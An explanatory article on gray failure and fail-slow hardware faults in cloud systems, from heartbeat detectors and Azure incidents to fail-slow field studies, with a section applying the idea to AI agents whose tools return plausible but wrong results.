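# Gray failure and fail-slow faults in cloud systems as a model for agents whose tools degrade silently

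## Failures that health checks miss

A gray failure is a fault in a large computer system that harms the programs relying on the faulty part but goes unnoticed by the system's own health checks. A closely related fault, called fail-slow, leaves a part working correctly but far below its normal speed. Researchers have described such faults since the early 2000s. In *Gray Failure*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2017) attributed most of the service incidents they had seen in Azure, Microsoft's cloud, to gray failure. AI agents, which carry out tasks by having a language model call other software, now face a similar problem when a search tool or database reports success but returns a plausible but wrong result.

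### Spare parts and heartbeats

A cloud service such as a file store or an email system runs on many ordinary machines, sometimes thousands. Each machine holds some of the data or does some of the work, and the service can keep running if any one of them fails. A file store, for instance, keeps copies of every file on several machines. When one machine fails, the service reads from another copy and makes a new one elsewhere, and somebody replaces the hardware later. This redundancy allows the service to be more reliable than the machines it runs on.

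Redundancy also works only if a person or program notices the failure, because a spare copy doesn't help a user whose requests still go to the broken machine. Huang and colleagues note that a cloud has vast resources for replacing failed components, but they are useful only if something detects the failure.

The usual health check is the heartbeat, a short message that each machine sends at regular intervals to show that it is running. Software called a failure detector tracks these messages and lists the machines that have stopped sending them. *Unreliable Failure Detectors for Reliable Distributed Systems* (Chandra and Toueg, 1996) describes a simple version. Each running program, or process, q periodically sends all the others a message meaning "q is alive". If another process, p, doesn't receive the message within a set time, the timeout, it adds q to a list of suspects. If the message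 arrives late, p takes q off the list and lengthens the timeout for q to avoid repeating the mistake.

*The Failure Detector Abstraction*, by Freiling, Guerraoui and Kuznetsov, describes the trade-off in choosing a timeout: a short one marks busy machines as failed, and a long one leaves everybody waiting on a dead machine. On the internet, where delays vary widely, even a long timeout can mark a working machine as failed, though this is less likely.

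This kind of detector looks only for crashes. Suspecting a slow process counts as an error, which Chandra and Toueg correct by having the detector wait longer next time. They designed for a detector that makes mistakes because, when message delays have no upper limit, nobody can tell for certain whether a process has crashed or is only very slow. But a detector designed this way will pass a component that is alive and nearly useless.

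### The fail-stop assumption

Much of the theory of redundancy assumes that a broken component stops. Schneider's *Byzantine Generals in Action* (1984) defines a fail-stop processor by three properties: it halts instead of producing an erroneous result that other processors could see, any other processor can detect that it has halted, and part of its storage survives and stays readable, so another processor can resume the work. A job that needs N such processors can survive up to f failures if the operator supplies N + f.

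Schneider also conceded that most real processors are not even good approximations of this ideal, and he designed a better one. To withstand a single fault, two processors run the same program while three others hold copies of the storage and compare the pair's write requests. If the requests differ, the storage processors halt the pair. The design turns a wrong result into a stop, which the rest of the system can handle, but it needs several machines to do the work of one.

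The opposite extreme from fail-stop is a Byzantine fault, in which a component may behave in any way at all, including sending different answers to different recipients. Huang and colleagues place gray failure between the two, because the component appears to be working but has a serious problem. Many familiar redundancy techniques, such as RAID disk arrays and primary/backup servers, fall on the fail-stop side of their chart.

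*Fail-Slow at Scale* (Gunawi, Suminto and colleagues, 2018), a study of slow hardware in large installations, reports that vibration can cut a disk's throughput by three orders of magnitude, to 100 kilobytes per second. If this happens to a disk in the file store, a one-gigabyte file that used to take about ten seconds to read takes nearly three hours. The machine's heartbeat is a few bytes long and need not touch the disk, so it can keep arriving on time. The failure detector then lists the machine as healthy while every program waiting for a file from that disk is stuck.

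The Paper Trail's *Gray Failures* (2020), a commentary on the Azure work, describes an even simpler case. A service runs two threads (strands of a program that run side by side), one for requests and one for heartbeats. When the request thread jams, the heartbeat thread keeps running, so the failure detector treats the service as available even though no one can use it. Designers separate the threads to keep heartbeats from interfering with real traffic, but combining them causes a different problem. In *The Case for Limping-Hardware Tolerant Clouds*, Do and Gunawi (2013) reviewed developers' reports on several widely used data systems and found designs in which one thread did several jobs, so a slow disk could also delay heartbeats. Slow storage or a slow network link could then lead the system to declare a working machine dead.

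Do and Gunawi also measured the effect of a slow machine. They ran three jobs on a cluster of five machines: a word count on Hadoop, which splits large computations across machines; a 512-megabyte write to HDFS, Hadoop's file system; and 100,000 insertions into a database, HBase. In some runs they crashed one machine, and in others they throttled its network link to 10, 1 or 0.1 megabits per second. The crash barely lengthened the jobs, because the systems moved the work elsewhere. The slow link made them take orders of magnitude longer, and the HBase job failed at the lowest speed. None of the systems detected the slow machine and worked around it.

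In HDFS, the cause was a timeout. The system transfers data in 64-kilobyte packets and abandons a machine only after 60 seconds without any response to a packet. A link that delivers one packet just inside each minute, a little over one kilobyte per second, never triggers the timeout, and at that rate the 512-megabyte write would take more than five days. The test was small, with five machines running 2013 software, but the weakness is easy to generalise because a timeout of this type detects only missing responses, and a very slow disk still responds.

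These faults have had several names. Remzi and Andrea Arpaci-Dusseau wrote about "fail-stutter" faults in 2001, and Do and Gunawi wrote about "limping hardware" in 2013. The term "gray failure" followed in 2017. In 2018, Gunawi and colleagues used "fail-slow" for hardware that still works but performs worse than expected. That term has remained in use, and *Understanding and Detecting Fail-Slow Hardware Failure Bugs in Cloud Systems* (Dong, Hua and colleagues, 2025) uses it for the state between healthy and fail-stop.

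Writers still use the terms loosely. Helland, in *fail fast is failing fast*, applies "gray failure" to a server that runs slowly, which he considers far worse than one that fails at once. The terms are worth keeping separate, because a fail-slow component does its work correctly but late, whereas a gray failure occurs when at least one client (any program, agent or person that depends on the component) finds it unhealthy while the monitor (whatever judges its health) reports it healthy. The slow disk is both. If an operator installed a monitor that timed its reads and raised an alarm, the fault would still be fail-slow but no longer gray.

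### Agents, tool calls and harnesses

A language model takes in text and produces text, so it cannot search a catalogue or open a file on its own. An agent is a language model with a loop that lets it repeatedly use other programs, called tools. It usually reaches a tool through an application programming interface (API), the set of requests that a piece of software accepts from other software.

The loop starts when the model receives the user's question and a description of each tool. The model writes a tool call, a short piece of text in a fixed format that names a tool and fills in its parameters. The harness, the ordinary code around the model, reads the call, sends the actual request and adds the response to the model's context, the text the model works from at its next step. The model then writes either another call or a final answer. *SilentProbe* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) let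 this cycle run for up to four turns in its experiments. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi, 2026) allowed 16 in its main tests.

Once a number is in the context, later steps can build on it. An agent might look up how many samples a laboratory holds, subtract that from the number an experiment needs, and order the difference. If the first number is wrong, the subtraction is still correct and the order still goes through, but for the wrong quantity. Dip and colleagues observe that the agent's answer can only be as good as the tool results it reads.

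Most broken tool calls are easy to spot because the tool returns an error, rejects the request, times out or sends back garbled data. An agent that meets one of these loud failures can try again, use another tool or tell the user. In a silent failure, the tool reports success but returns content that does not correctly answer the request.

Dip and colleagues' leading example is a catalogue search. In a version with invented numbers, a catalogue holds 90 liver samples, 20 of them frozen, and a user asks how many are frozen. The agent filters the search by organ and storage method, spelling both filter names as the documentation does, but the documentation has the second name slightly wrong. The search ignores the filter it does not recognise, counts all the liver samples and returns 90 with HTTP status 200, the standard code for a successful request. The response is well formed, and 90 is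 a plausible count.

Li and colleagues saw this happen in a real service, a commercial people-search product, when they sent it four queries that varied the seniority and the format of the company size. With the size range written "51,200", as the vendor requires, a search for vice presidents found 28,417 people. With the range written "51-200", it found 160,884, the same total as with no size filter. When they kept the correct range but wrote "vice_president" instead of the vendor's "vp", the count was zero. All four responses had status 200 and no error field. The identical totals show that the service ignored the misformatted filter, but only someone who has made both calls can see this. An agent that made only one of them has a single large number and no reason to doubt it. The zero is a little less dangerous because a careful reader might find it suspicious.

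The harness, rather than the tool, can turn a detectable failure into a silent one. *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026) describes a test set-up in which the agent receives an empty object when a tool call exceeds 30 seconds, and the run continues. The set-up records the failed call, so the researchers can find it afterwards, but the agent receives only the empty object, which is easy to mistake for a search that found nothing.

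### From the disk to the search

With both the slow disk and the degraded search, the health signal covers less than people assume. A heartbeat shows that a machine is switched on and connected, and a status of 200 shows that a server accepted a request and sent something back. Neither shows that the client got what it needed. Cloud engineers have spent years studying slow disks, but it is still unclear how much of what they learned applies to search.

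There is reason to doubt the comparison between slow hardware and silently degraded agent tools. When a disk delivers the right data late, the delay is evidence of the fault to any program waiting for the data, even if the monitor has none. A search tool that returns a wrong number on time gives no such evidence, and the agent may be the only client in a position to notice the error. On the scale from fail-stop to Byzantine faults, a component that returns wrong values is some way closer to Byzantine than one that is merely slow.

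The phrase "silent failure" tends to hide another difference between the two examples, which is that the disk once worked. In the most common pattern that Gunawi and colleagues found, a device performs normally at first, then drops to a lower speed and stays there until someone repairs it. The equivalent for an agent is silent degradation, in which a tool that used to answer a call properly no longer does. If the catalogue's owner renames the storage filter on Tuesday and the search still accepts the old name without applying it, a call that returned 20 results on Monday returns 90 on Wednesday.

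In Dip and colleagues' version, the documentation was wrong from the start, so the search has never applied that filter for anyone who followed it. This is an interface mismatch, in which a tool has always ignored or misread a request that its documentation seems to allow. Li and colleagues' people search is also a mismatch, since their totals differed because of how they wrote the query, not because the service changed. Mismatches are easier to study than degradations because a researcher can find one with a handful of queries, whereas catching a degradation means watching the same tool before and after it goes wrong.

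This distinction determines how useful a record of past results is. Old counts differ from new ones after a degradation, but after years of mismatch they are all wrong in the same way, and a monitor that learned what is normal from them would treat the error as normal. Hardware can also have this problem. Gunawi and colleagues mention new machines whose built-in start-up software set the processors to run too slowly, and such machines have no earlier period of faster performance for comparison.

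Testing a tool once, on the day it is connected, may be enough to catch a mismatch. The test can run the search with and without the filter. Equal counts are a reason for suspicion, though they also occur when every record satisfies the filter. A tool that degrades later will pass on the first day, so somebody has to keep running the test.

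## Differential observability and its limits

Engineers used the term "gray failure" loosely before anybody defined it. In the slides for their 2017 talk, Huang and colleagues list some of its meanings: a performance problem, an intermittent bug, a memory leak that slowly brings a system down, and a 2% packet loss that some people count as a failure and others don't. They instead defined gray failure by differential observability, which occurs when a system appears to be working to a monitor but not to a client, or the reverse.

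Their model has a system, such as a storage service or a data centre's network, and a monitor that assesses the system's health from the probes it sends or the reports it receives. A reactor acts on that assessment, for example by restarting a machine or rerouting traffic. Clients use the system, and can be websites, data analysis jobs, other cloud services or human operators. They get information about the system's health just by using it, because they encounter slow replies and errors. One program can fill two of these roles. In Azure's storage service, the same manager assessed the servers' health and acted on the assessment.

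Huang and colleagues define a gray failure as one in which at least one client has problems with the system while the monitor still classifies it as healthy, even if thousands of other clients work normally.

*Advanced Multi-AZ Resilience Patterns*, a guide from Amazon Web Services (AWS), gives a hypothetical example of a slowdown that affects one client without triggering an alarm. Three clients use a system with average delays of 50, 53 and 56 milliseconds, and the monitor raises an alarm if the overall average passes 60. The first client's delay then rises to 70, which may exceed its own timeout. The other two see no change, and the overall average stays just under 60, so there is no alarm. Each client's delay affects the average less as the number of clients grows. With a hundred equally busy clients and the same starting average, one client's delay could rise by almost 700 milliseconds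 before the alarm went off.

The definition compares verdicts without reference to the system's true condition. This makes it practical, because nobody has to specify in advance everything a healthy storage service does, but it also relies on clients to detect when something is wrong.

### Four combinations of verdicts

The monitor and the clients can each find the system healthy or unhealthy, which gives four combinations.

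| | Every client finds the system healthy | At least one client finds it unhealthy |
|---|---|---|
| **Monitor reports healthy** | Healthy, or a minor hidden fault | Gray failure |
| **Monitor reports unhealthy** | A fault that redundancy hides from clients, or a false alarm | A crash or other detected failure |

Even when both sides find the system healthy, it may contain a fault that has not affected anyone yet. AWS described one after an outage in 2012. Its engineers had replaced a failed server that collected data from storage servers, but the new server's address didn't reach all of its internal directories, so some storage servers kept trying to contact the old one. The collection service could tolerate missing data, so this caused no immediate trouble and set off no alarm. But the failed attempts triggered a memory leak in the storage servers' reporting software.

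Huang and colleagues use a memory leak to show how a fault typically develops. At first the system suppresses the leak. Then the machine runs short of memory and its clients are affected, but the monitor still reports it healthy, which makes this a gray failure. Eventually the machine goes down and the monitor detects the failure. A fault that comes and goes can repeat this cycle many times. The AWS guide describes a less regular order, in which failures start gray, become detected, disappear behind redundancy and turn gray again.

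When the monitor finds the system unhealthy but its clients don't, the cause is usually harmless, such as a dead disk when the service can read from another copy. It can also be a false alarm, which can do damage if the reactor acts on it. During a long AWS outage in October 2025, health checks failed for some load balancer machines (which spread incoming traffic across servers) even though the machines and the servers behind them were working, according to heise's *AWS Outage*. The results flipped between pass and fail, so the system kept taking working machines out of service and putting them back. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* reports connection errors on some load balancers from 5:30 a.m. to 2:09 p.m. on 20 October. Clients were having trouble by then, partly because the system had acted on false alarms.

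Redundancy best handles the last combination, in which both the monitor and at least one client detect a problem. Because the monitor has detected the failure, the reactor can replace the broken part.

### Incidents at Azure

Azure runs customers' programs on virtual machines, each of which behaves like a separate computer but shares a physical machine with others. In the setup Huang and colleagues describe, a small program inside each virtual machine sends heartbeats to an agent on the same physical machine, and that agent reports to a central controller. If the heartbeats stop, the system reboots the virtual machine.

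In the gray version, a virtual machine had severe network problems, but its heartbeats kept arriving because they travelled over a local connection within the physical machine. The controller therefore listed the virtual machine as healthy and took no action, even though the customer couldn't log in. Recovery began only after a user reported the problem, so users could suffer for a long time before then.

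The storage incident was worse because the monitor did eventually react. Azure's storage service keeps data on many servers, and a manager chooses which of them receive each new write. One server was nearly out of free space, but a bug prevented the manager from detecting this, so the manager kept sending it writes until it crashed and rebooted. The reboot freed no space, but the manager listed the server as healthy because it was running again, and sent it more writes until it crashed again.

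After enough of these crashes, the manager marked the server as beyond repair and removed it permanently. The service then had to rebuild the server's data on the remaining servers, which used up their free space. More of them had the same problem, and the failure spread through the service.

Suppose five servers are each 75% full. If the manager removes one, the other four have to hold the same data and become about 94% full. If it then removes a second, the remaining three would need to hold 125% of their capacity.

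The storage server was in gray failure whenever it kept running without free space, because customers' virtual machines got errors while the manager reported it healthy. Each time the server crashed, the manager briefly detected the failure too. According to the slides, the difference in observation had disappeared by the end, but too late to help.

The Paper Trail objects that this is mostly an example of bad repair. Removing a full server puts more load on the others even if the monitor has diagnosed the fault perfectly. Guo, McDirmid and colleagues had already warned in *Failure Recovery* that recovery can spread a small failure from machine to machine until a whole cloud service goes down, and they proposed that recovery should above all do no harm. The objection is fair for the final stage, but detection still mattered earlier. If the manager had detected that the server was short of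 space, it could have stopped sending writes there before the first crash.

Huang and colleagues also describe a gray failure that leads people to blame the wrong system. An Azure virtual machine runs in one group of machines and reaches its disk in another group over a network. If the storage or the network fails and no monitor detects it, the virtual machine can't reach its disk and may crash. The monitor on the computing side detects the crash and may attribute it to the computing side. The teams responsible for different parts then blame each other, because none of them has clear evidence of the cause. The virtual machine is a component of the computing system but also a client of the storage system, and its crash was a client-side sign of the storage failure.

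In a 2024 talk, Huang and Ze Li of Azure presented case studies of how Microsoft applies differential observability. Huang had already worked on Panorama, a system that collects evidence of faults from clients.

### When more switches make things worse

The remaining Azure case concerns redundancy. A data centre's core switches carry traffic between its different parts, and operators install several so that the network can route around one that crashes. But a switch with a gray failure might drop only some of its packets. The other switches still register it as a working neighbour, so the network keeps using it. The sender has to resend the lost packets, which delays the reply.

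How much a faulty switch matters depends on the client. A simple web server might send one request through one switch and wait for one reply. A search engine sends parts of a query to many machines at once and can't finish until nearly all of them answer. If it spreads m such requests at random over n switches, the chance that at least one goes through a particular switch is 1 − ((n − 1)/n)ᵐ. With the 10 switches and 1,000 back-end machines in StorageMojo's *how high redundancy can hurt availability* (2017), this chance is practically 100%, so almost every query uses every switch.

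Now suppose that each switch is faulty with probability p. The chance that a query using all n switches meets at least one faulty switch is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at 0.1%, adding switches makes no difference to the web server but hurts the search engine:

| Core switches | Web request using one switch | Search query using every switch |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| 16 | 0.1% | 1.6% |
| 64 | 0.1% | 6.2% |

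If the faults were crashes, extra switches would help both. The network would route around a crashed switch and would be cut off only if all four crashed at once, which has a probability of one in a trillion.

The calculation assumes that switches fail independently, that each has the same chance of failing however many there are, and that the network never routes around a gray one. The first assumption is doubtful, since switches from one manufacturer may share a software bug. In the extreme case where they all fail together, a query has a 0.1% chance of meeting a faulty switch, whether there are 4 switches or 64.

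It also counts every contact with a faulty switch as a failure, which exaggerates the effect. Suppose a faulty switch drops 1% of its packets and a query sends 1,000 packets spread over all the switches. The chance of losing at least one packet is then about 0.4% with 4 switches and 0.9% with 64. More queries meet a faulty switch in the larger network, but each sends fewer packets through it. Adding switches therefore still raises this client's chance of losing a packet, but by a factor of about two and a half here instead of fifteen. A search engine that can answer without its slowest few replies would do better still.

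In *Paper review. Gray Failure*, the computer scientist Murat Demirbas sees this setup as the opposite of redundancy, because redundancy means that a job succeeds if some of the components work, whereas the search query needs all of them to work. The Paper Trail points out that more hardware always means more faults, gray or not. Both are right about the arithmetic, but the same switches are spares for the web server, and an operator who adds them for the web server may not know that another client depends on every one.

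Networks for training AI models now have this dependence by design. Training involves a few very large transfers, so many operators use switches that spray the packets of each transfer across all available paths. Krebs, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *SpraySense*, simulated a network with eight paths in which one link dropped 3% of its packets. Only 0.375% of the packets in an affected transfer were lost, but the 99th-percentile time for exchanges between machines was at least 14.7% longer than in a healthy network. Training alternates between computing and exchanging data, so one late transfer can hold up the whole cluster.

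### Poor monitors and unclear standards

Some gray failures exist only because the monitor works poorly. Huang and colleagues call these extrinsic, since engineers can remove them by fixing the monitor. The bug that hid the storage server's lack of space is an example. The virtual machine's heartbeats might also be fairly easy to improve, for instance by sending some of them over the network that customers use.

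Other gray failures are intrinsic. In many of the cases that Huang and colleagues investigated, each component had only a partial view, and detecting the fault required observations from several places. A cloud provider also can't measure everything its clients see, because too many clients use the system for different purposes. It can send test requests that imitate common uses, but these will miss a fault that affects only an unusual one.

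Demirbas prefers the simpler explanation that the designers left something out of the specification. If they had written down what healthy behaviour was, they would have noticed that their monitor didn't check for all of it. On this view, the virtual machine's specification should have included what it required from its disk, and the virtual machine should have raised an alarm when the disk didn't meet those requirements.

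In practice, few people can write such a specification. Mogul and Wilkes (2019), in *Nines are Not Enough*, drew on their experience at Google to explain why promises about cloud services are "insanely hard to specify". Even "monthly uptime" is unclear. A virtual machine might count as up when the provider has allocated it, when its operating system is running, or only when somebody can reach it from the internet. Slowdowns while the provider moves it to other hardware may or may not count as downtime.

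Clients also want different things. Mogul and Wilkes suggest that people at a cash machine may tolerate frequent 15-second delays better than one long outage that forces a second trip. A retailer cares far more about an outage on Black Friday than one of the same length in March. Measuring also costs money, so a provider that can afford only five-minute averages cannot check a promise about every minute.

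Huang and colleagues' definition avoids this problem by using each client's own standard. The 2% packet loss is a gray failure if it ruins one client's work but stays within the monitor's limits, regardless of how it affects other clients. Demirbas is right that a complete specification would make per-client standards unnecessary, but nobody is likely to have one for a system with many unknown clients.

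Relying on clients works only if they can recognise harm. Mogul and Wilkes note that a customer may not discover that a provider has lost or damaged stored data until years or decades later. Until then, the storage looks healthy to both the monitor and the customer, so the system falls in the same box of the table as one with nothing wrong.

Faulty processor chips can have the same effect. *Silent Data Corruption by 10x Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (2025) describes programs that finish without any error but produce different output than they would on a working chip. According to the paper, the number of defective chips that slip through factory tests into data centres is at least ten times the published industry targets. A client that receives only the corrupted output may have nothing to compare it with. So although somebody noticed most of the faults behind the 2017 model,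 clouds also have faults that no client notices.

### An agent that accepts the answer

Applying Huang and colleagues' model to AI agents is an inference from their definition, since they did not write about agents. The application requires three viewpoints. The platform's monitor records that a tool replied, how long it took and what status it returned. The agent receives the content of the reply. The third viewpoint is the ground truth of whether that content correctly answers the request, which may not be available to either the monitor or the agent.

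*FailureAtlas* (2026), a catalogue of failures in services that connect applications to several companies' language models, notes that common monitoring tools count a request as successful if it returns status 200 within an acceptable time. These tools still record a success when a program between the user and the model drops one of the user's messages and the model makes up an answer.

Suppose the catalogue search ignores a misspelled filter and returns 90 frozen liver samples when there are only 20. The monitor records a fast reply with status 200, so it reports the search as healthy. The error counts as a gray failure only if the agent suspects that 90 is wrong, because the definition requires the agent's assessment to differ from the monitor's. If the agent accepts 90, the two assessments agree and the definition doesn't cover the error.

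An agent can also be wrong in the other direction. If a catalogue truly contains no frozen samples and the agent refuses to believe a count of zero, the definition registers a gray failure in a search that worked perfectly. When the monitor reports healthy and the agent is the only client, there are four possibilities:

| The tool's answer | The agent's verdict | Under the 2017 definition |
|---|---|---|
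| Correct | Accepts it | Healthy |
| Correct | Doubts it | Gray failure, though nothing is wrong |
| Wrong | Doubts it | Gray failure |
| Wrong | Accepts it | Healthy, though the answer is wrong |

The case in the last row is common. In tests on real services, Li and colleagues found that models detected a silent failure in only 12% of cases. The definition would therefore miss most of these failures if it relied on the agents' verdicts.

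Unlike a client waiting for a slow disk, the agent has to judge whether the content is right, and it often called the tool because it didn't know the answer. Wu (2026), in *When Errors Become Narratives*, adds that a language model can turn an error into a convincing false report, which he calls "fail-plausible" behaviour, so the reader is misled as well as uninformed.

The person is also a client and may discover the error later. If somebody in the laboratory opens the freezer and counts 20 samples, a client now finds the search unhealthy, and the case meets the definition of gray failure. By then the agent may already have used the wrong number to place an order. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) describes an attempt to shorten this delay with a program that reads an agent system's output every day and looks for the kind of false content that the system's human user previously caught.

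One way to repair the definition is to compare an agent's performance with its normal ability. *MeshHeal* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) defines gray failure in a network of agents as a lasting drop below that level while the agent stays available and keeps sending well-formed replies. Each agent's true health is hidden, so the others have to infer it from the quality of its work. A single wrong answer doesn't count as gray failure, because healthy agents make mistakes too.

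In their system, a neighbouring agent with the relevant ability scores each piece of work three times. If the middle score is low or the scores vary widely, two reviewers discuss the work and replace it if they still find it poor. The system also keeps the scores so it can stop giving tasks to an agent that does badly over time. Chen and colleagues controlled the model behind each agent so they would know which ones had really failed, using a strong model for the abilities a healthy agent was supposed to have and a weak one for the rest. On reasoning, mathematics and general knowledge questions, their system answered 83.9% correctly while some agents were degraded, compared with 80.7% for the best alternative. It also used less than half as many tokens (the units of text that models process).

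The result shows that reviewers can help when they can judge the work. A reviewer of a mathematics problem has the whole problem and can solve it again, but a reviewer of the sample count has only the number 90, so a second model is likely to find it as plausible as the first model did. The definition also assumes that the agent once performed better, so it wouldn't cover an interface mismatch like the catalogue's.

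For tools, then, the 2017 model needs at least one client that can judge a reply's content using evidence besides the reply itself. The client might look up the same fact elsewhere, or make another call whose result should be related to the first. The harness in Dip and colleagues' work includes a check of the second kind, which changes a filter's value to see whether the result changes. If the catalogue returns 90 for frozen samples and 90 for every other storage method, this is grounds for the harness to reject the count, even if the agent would have accepted it.

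If the harness counts as a client, the original definition applies again, because the monitor reports the tool as healthy while a client finds it unhealthy. But the harness can detect only the faults it tests for. If the search applied the filter correctly to a month-old copy of the catalogue, changing the filter would still change the count, and the harness would accept the stale number.

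## How hardware slows down without stopping

Before 2018, the published evidence on slow hardware consisted of scattered anecdotes. Gunawi and colleagues found only about eight anecdotes per paper in earlier work, so they asked the people who run large clusters for more. The first version of their study, from 2018, has 101 incident reports from 12 institutions. A later journal version has 114 reports from 14 institutions: seven companies, four universities and three national laboratories. The institutions' clusters ranged from about 100 machines to more than 10,000.

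Engineers and operators wrote the reports as plain text, about incidents severe enough to still remember vividly. The incidents date from 2000 to 2018, and only 30 of the reports predate 2010. The study left out slowdowns that engineers expect, such as a disk slowing down when programs read from it in random order.

Each institution contributed only one report per cause, so the counts are not failure rates. Twenty network cards slowed by corrupted memory at one company would count as one report, and the same fault at a second company would add another. Gunawi and colleagues had hoped to measure rates, but many institutions kept no performance records for their hardware, and others had no permission to take part. One large institution supplied tens of thousands of repair tickets, but its staff had no standard term for slow hardware, and a search for "slow" produced hundreds of unrelated results.

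In a later study, Panda, Ke and colleagues (2019) detected 232 fail-slow incidents over seven months in storage systems deployed by the company Nutanix, and calculated an annual rate of 1.02%. If that rate applies to each machine, a cluster of 10,000 would have about a hundred such faults a year. Dong and colleagues cite a study of more than a million solid-state drives in which 1.41% became fail-slow within four months.

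### Causes inside and outside the device

Some of the 114 reports involve more than one cause, so the causes add up to 125:

| Cause | Count | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Device errors and wear | 45 | A worn solid-state drive has to read the same data several times |
| Firmware (software built into the device) | 21 | A drive delays requests by exact multiples of 250 microseconds |
| Environment | 20 | A loose network cable adds delays of up to hundreds of milliseconds |
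| Temperature | 12 | A clogged air filter overheats a switch, which then loses 10% of its packets |
| Configuration | 10 | An operator plugs a card into a slot with too few data lanes |
| Power | 8 | Busy machines in a rack leave too little power for their neighbours |
| Unknown | 9 | The operators replace the part without finding out what was wrong |

Temperature, power, environment and configuration account for 50 of the 125 causes, or 40%. (The text of the journal version gives 32% for external causes, which doesn't match its table.) In these cases the slow device may have nothing wrong with it, and replacing it won't help.

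Device errors account for 11 of the 15 causes of slowdowns in memory, but only 3 of the 27 in processors. Processors usually slow down because they are too hot, short of power or misconfigured. At one site 7,500 feet above sea level, processors slowed down to prevent heat damage because the vendor's cooling design didn't work well enough at that altitude.

### Constant, intermittent and partial slowness

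Constant slowness is the most common symptom, accounting for 61 of the 112 cases that Gunawi and colleagues sorted by hardware type. It is also the easiest to investigate, because operators can see the problem whenever they look.

In another 19 cases the slowness came and went. Some disks slowed down when the room was too cold and recovered when it warmed up. Other machines slowed down only while power-hungry programs ran elsewhere in the same rack.

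In 14 cases only part of a device was slow. One network lost 40% of its large packets and none of its small ones. Heartbeats and most simple connection tests use small packets, so they would have got through every time.

The remaining 18 cases were brief stops, in which a device disappeared and came back. Faulty firmware made some solid-state drives vanish from their controller and reappear later. In one data centre, an operator rocking in an office chair next to a storage cluster repeatedly knocked drives out of their slots. Brief stops are very hard to diagnose because a device that restarts itself often leaves no record of the reason.

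### How one fault becomes another

A component that stops completely (a fail-stop fault) can slow down others that depend on it. In one deployment, each group of four machines shared two power supplies. When one supply died, the other couldn't run all four machines at full power, so their processors dropped to half speed. The machines ran an indexing service, which could no longer keep up with its requests. The operators had no information about the power supplies and saw only slow machines, and they took days to find the cause.

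Slowness can also come from the mechanisms that hide small errors. Drives retry failed reads and memory corrects flipped bits, so these errors never reach the software. This adds little delay while errors are rare. Suppose a failed read needs four retries, the most that Gunawi and colleagues saw in the field, and each retry takes as long as the first attempt. The average read then takes 0.04% longer if one first attempt in 10,000 fails, but five times as long if every first attempt fails. Even then, the drive returns correct data and reports no error.

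Networks are even more sensitive, because TCP, the standard method of sending data, slows down sharply when packets are lost. One link that normally carried 1 gigabit per second carried only 150 megabits per second when 1% of its packets were lost.

A drive can also slow down as parts of it fail. Gunawi and colleagues describe a solid-state drive that contains 1.5 terabytes but offers only 1 to the operating system, using the rest as working space when it clears out old data. If chips holding 0.4 terabytes fail, the drive still offers the full terabyte, but it has only a fifth of its working space left and must stop to clear out old data much more often.

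Slow components sometimes cause crashes. In one HBase database, a memory card running at a quarter of its normal speed caused a backlog of requests, which used up memory until programs crashed. Operators at another institution chose to have software shut down any machine whose temperature or voltage came close to its limit, because they preferred a stopped machine to a slow one.

Several of these conversions can happen in sequence. In one case a fan stopped, the other fans sped up to compensate, and their vibration slowed the disks. Vibration from faulty fans also caused the thousandfold drop in disk speed described earlier. The same drives ran at full speed in the office, so testing them there would never have revealed the fault. The fix was to add vibration dampers to the eight screws on each drive and replace about 10% of the fans.

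A second chain began when one network card slowed from 1 gigabit to 1 kilobit per second. Tasks on other machines that needed data from it had to wait. Each waiting task held one of its machine's limited task slots, and new jobs couldn't start without free slots. An operator described the 100-machine cluster as crawling "at a snail's pace".

### Weeks and months to find the cause

The two versions of the study give these times for pinpointing the faulty hardware:

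| Time | 101 reports | 114 reports |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes | 1% | 1% |
| Hours | 13% | 10% |
| Days | 13% | 11% |
| Weeks | 11% | 18% |
| Months | 17% | 23% |
| Unknown | 45% | 37% |

In the larger set, about two-thirds of the incidents with a known time took weeks or months to find. Engineers are more likely to remember an incident that took them two months than one they fixed in a few hours, so the typical slow fault may be easier to find than these figures suggest.

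Many of these faults took a long time to diagnose because the symptom appeared far from the cause. When some machines slowed down because their neighbours drew a lot of power, operators needed months to work out why, since neither the slow machines nor the power supply was defective. Several organisations didn't monitor their network cables and judged them by the traffic that passed through. At one of them, a bad cable cut a machine's connection from 10 gigabits per second to 100 megabits per second for almost two months. Different teams often looked after the software, machines, cooling and power, so nobody could see the whole chain from cause to symptom.

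Other faults disappeared under test. A vendor spent months trying to reproduce a slowdown at its sea-level laboratory, but the hardware slowed down only at high altitude. Some operators removed an intermittently slow device, found nothing wrong with it in the office and put it back, where it caused the same trouble again.

Sensible repairs could make a slowdown worse. When one system that recorded 2.8 billion measurements a minute began to fall behind, its operators added machines. The system fell further behind, and finding the cause took a month. The start-up software on the new machines had set their processors to run too slowly, but the system gave them as much work as the others.

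### How healthy machines get stuck

*Towards Reliable Cloud Systems* (Do, 2014) gives a full account of experiments on how slowness spreads, which Do and colleagues had published in 2013. They tested Hadoop, HDFS and HBase, as the earlier five-machine experiment had. They also tested the Cassandra database and ZooKeeper, which other systems use to coordinate their machines. In each experiment they slowed one network card or disk to a tenth, a hundredth or a thousandth of its normal speed. For comparison, they also crashed components.

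The team tested 22 kinds of operation, such as reading a file or restoring lost copies. In 15 of them, the system could get stuck at the speed of the slow component without switching to a healthy one, which Do calls "limplock".

The experiments show how Hadoop's defence against slow machines fails. A Hadoop job has map tasks, which each process a piece of the input, and reduce tasks, which collect results from all the map tasks. If one task falls behind the others in its job, Hadoop starts a backup copy elsewhere. A map task on a machine with a slow network card still finishes on time, because it reads its input from the local disk and writes its output there. But every reduce task then has to fetch some of that output through the slow card, so they all fall behind together. Hadoop doesn't detect the slowdown because it compares the reduce tasks only with one another.

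When only some of the reduce tasks needed the slow machine's output, Hadoop did start backup copies of those tasks, but the copies fetched their data from the same machine. Running the map task again on another machine would have fixed this. For this reason, *PBSE* (Suminto, Stuardo et al., 2017) bases the decision to start backups on network paths.

Do and colleagues ran a workload from Facebook on a 30-machine cluster in which one machine had a slow network card. As in the 100-machine cluster, stuck tasks also occupied slots on healthy machines. After 250 minutes, the 30-machine cluster was finishing about one job an hour, down from its normal rate of about 172.

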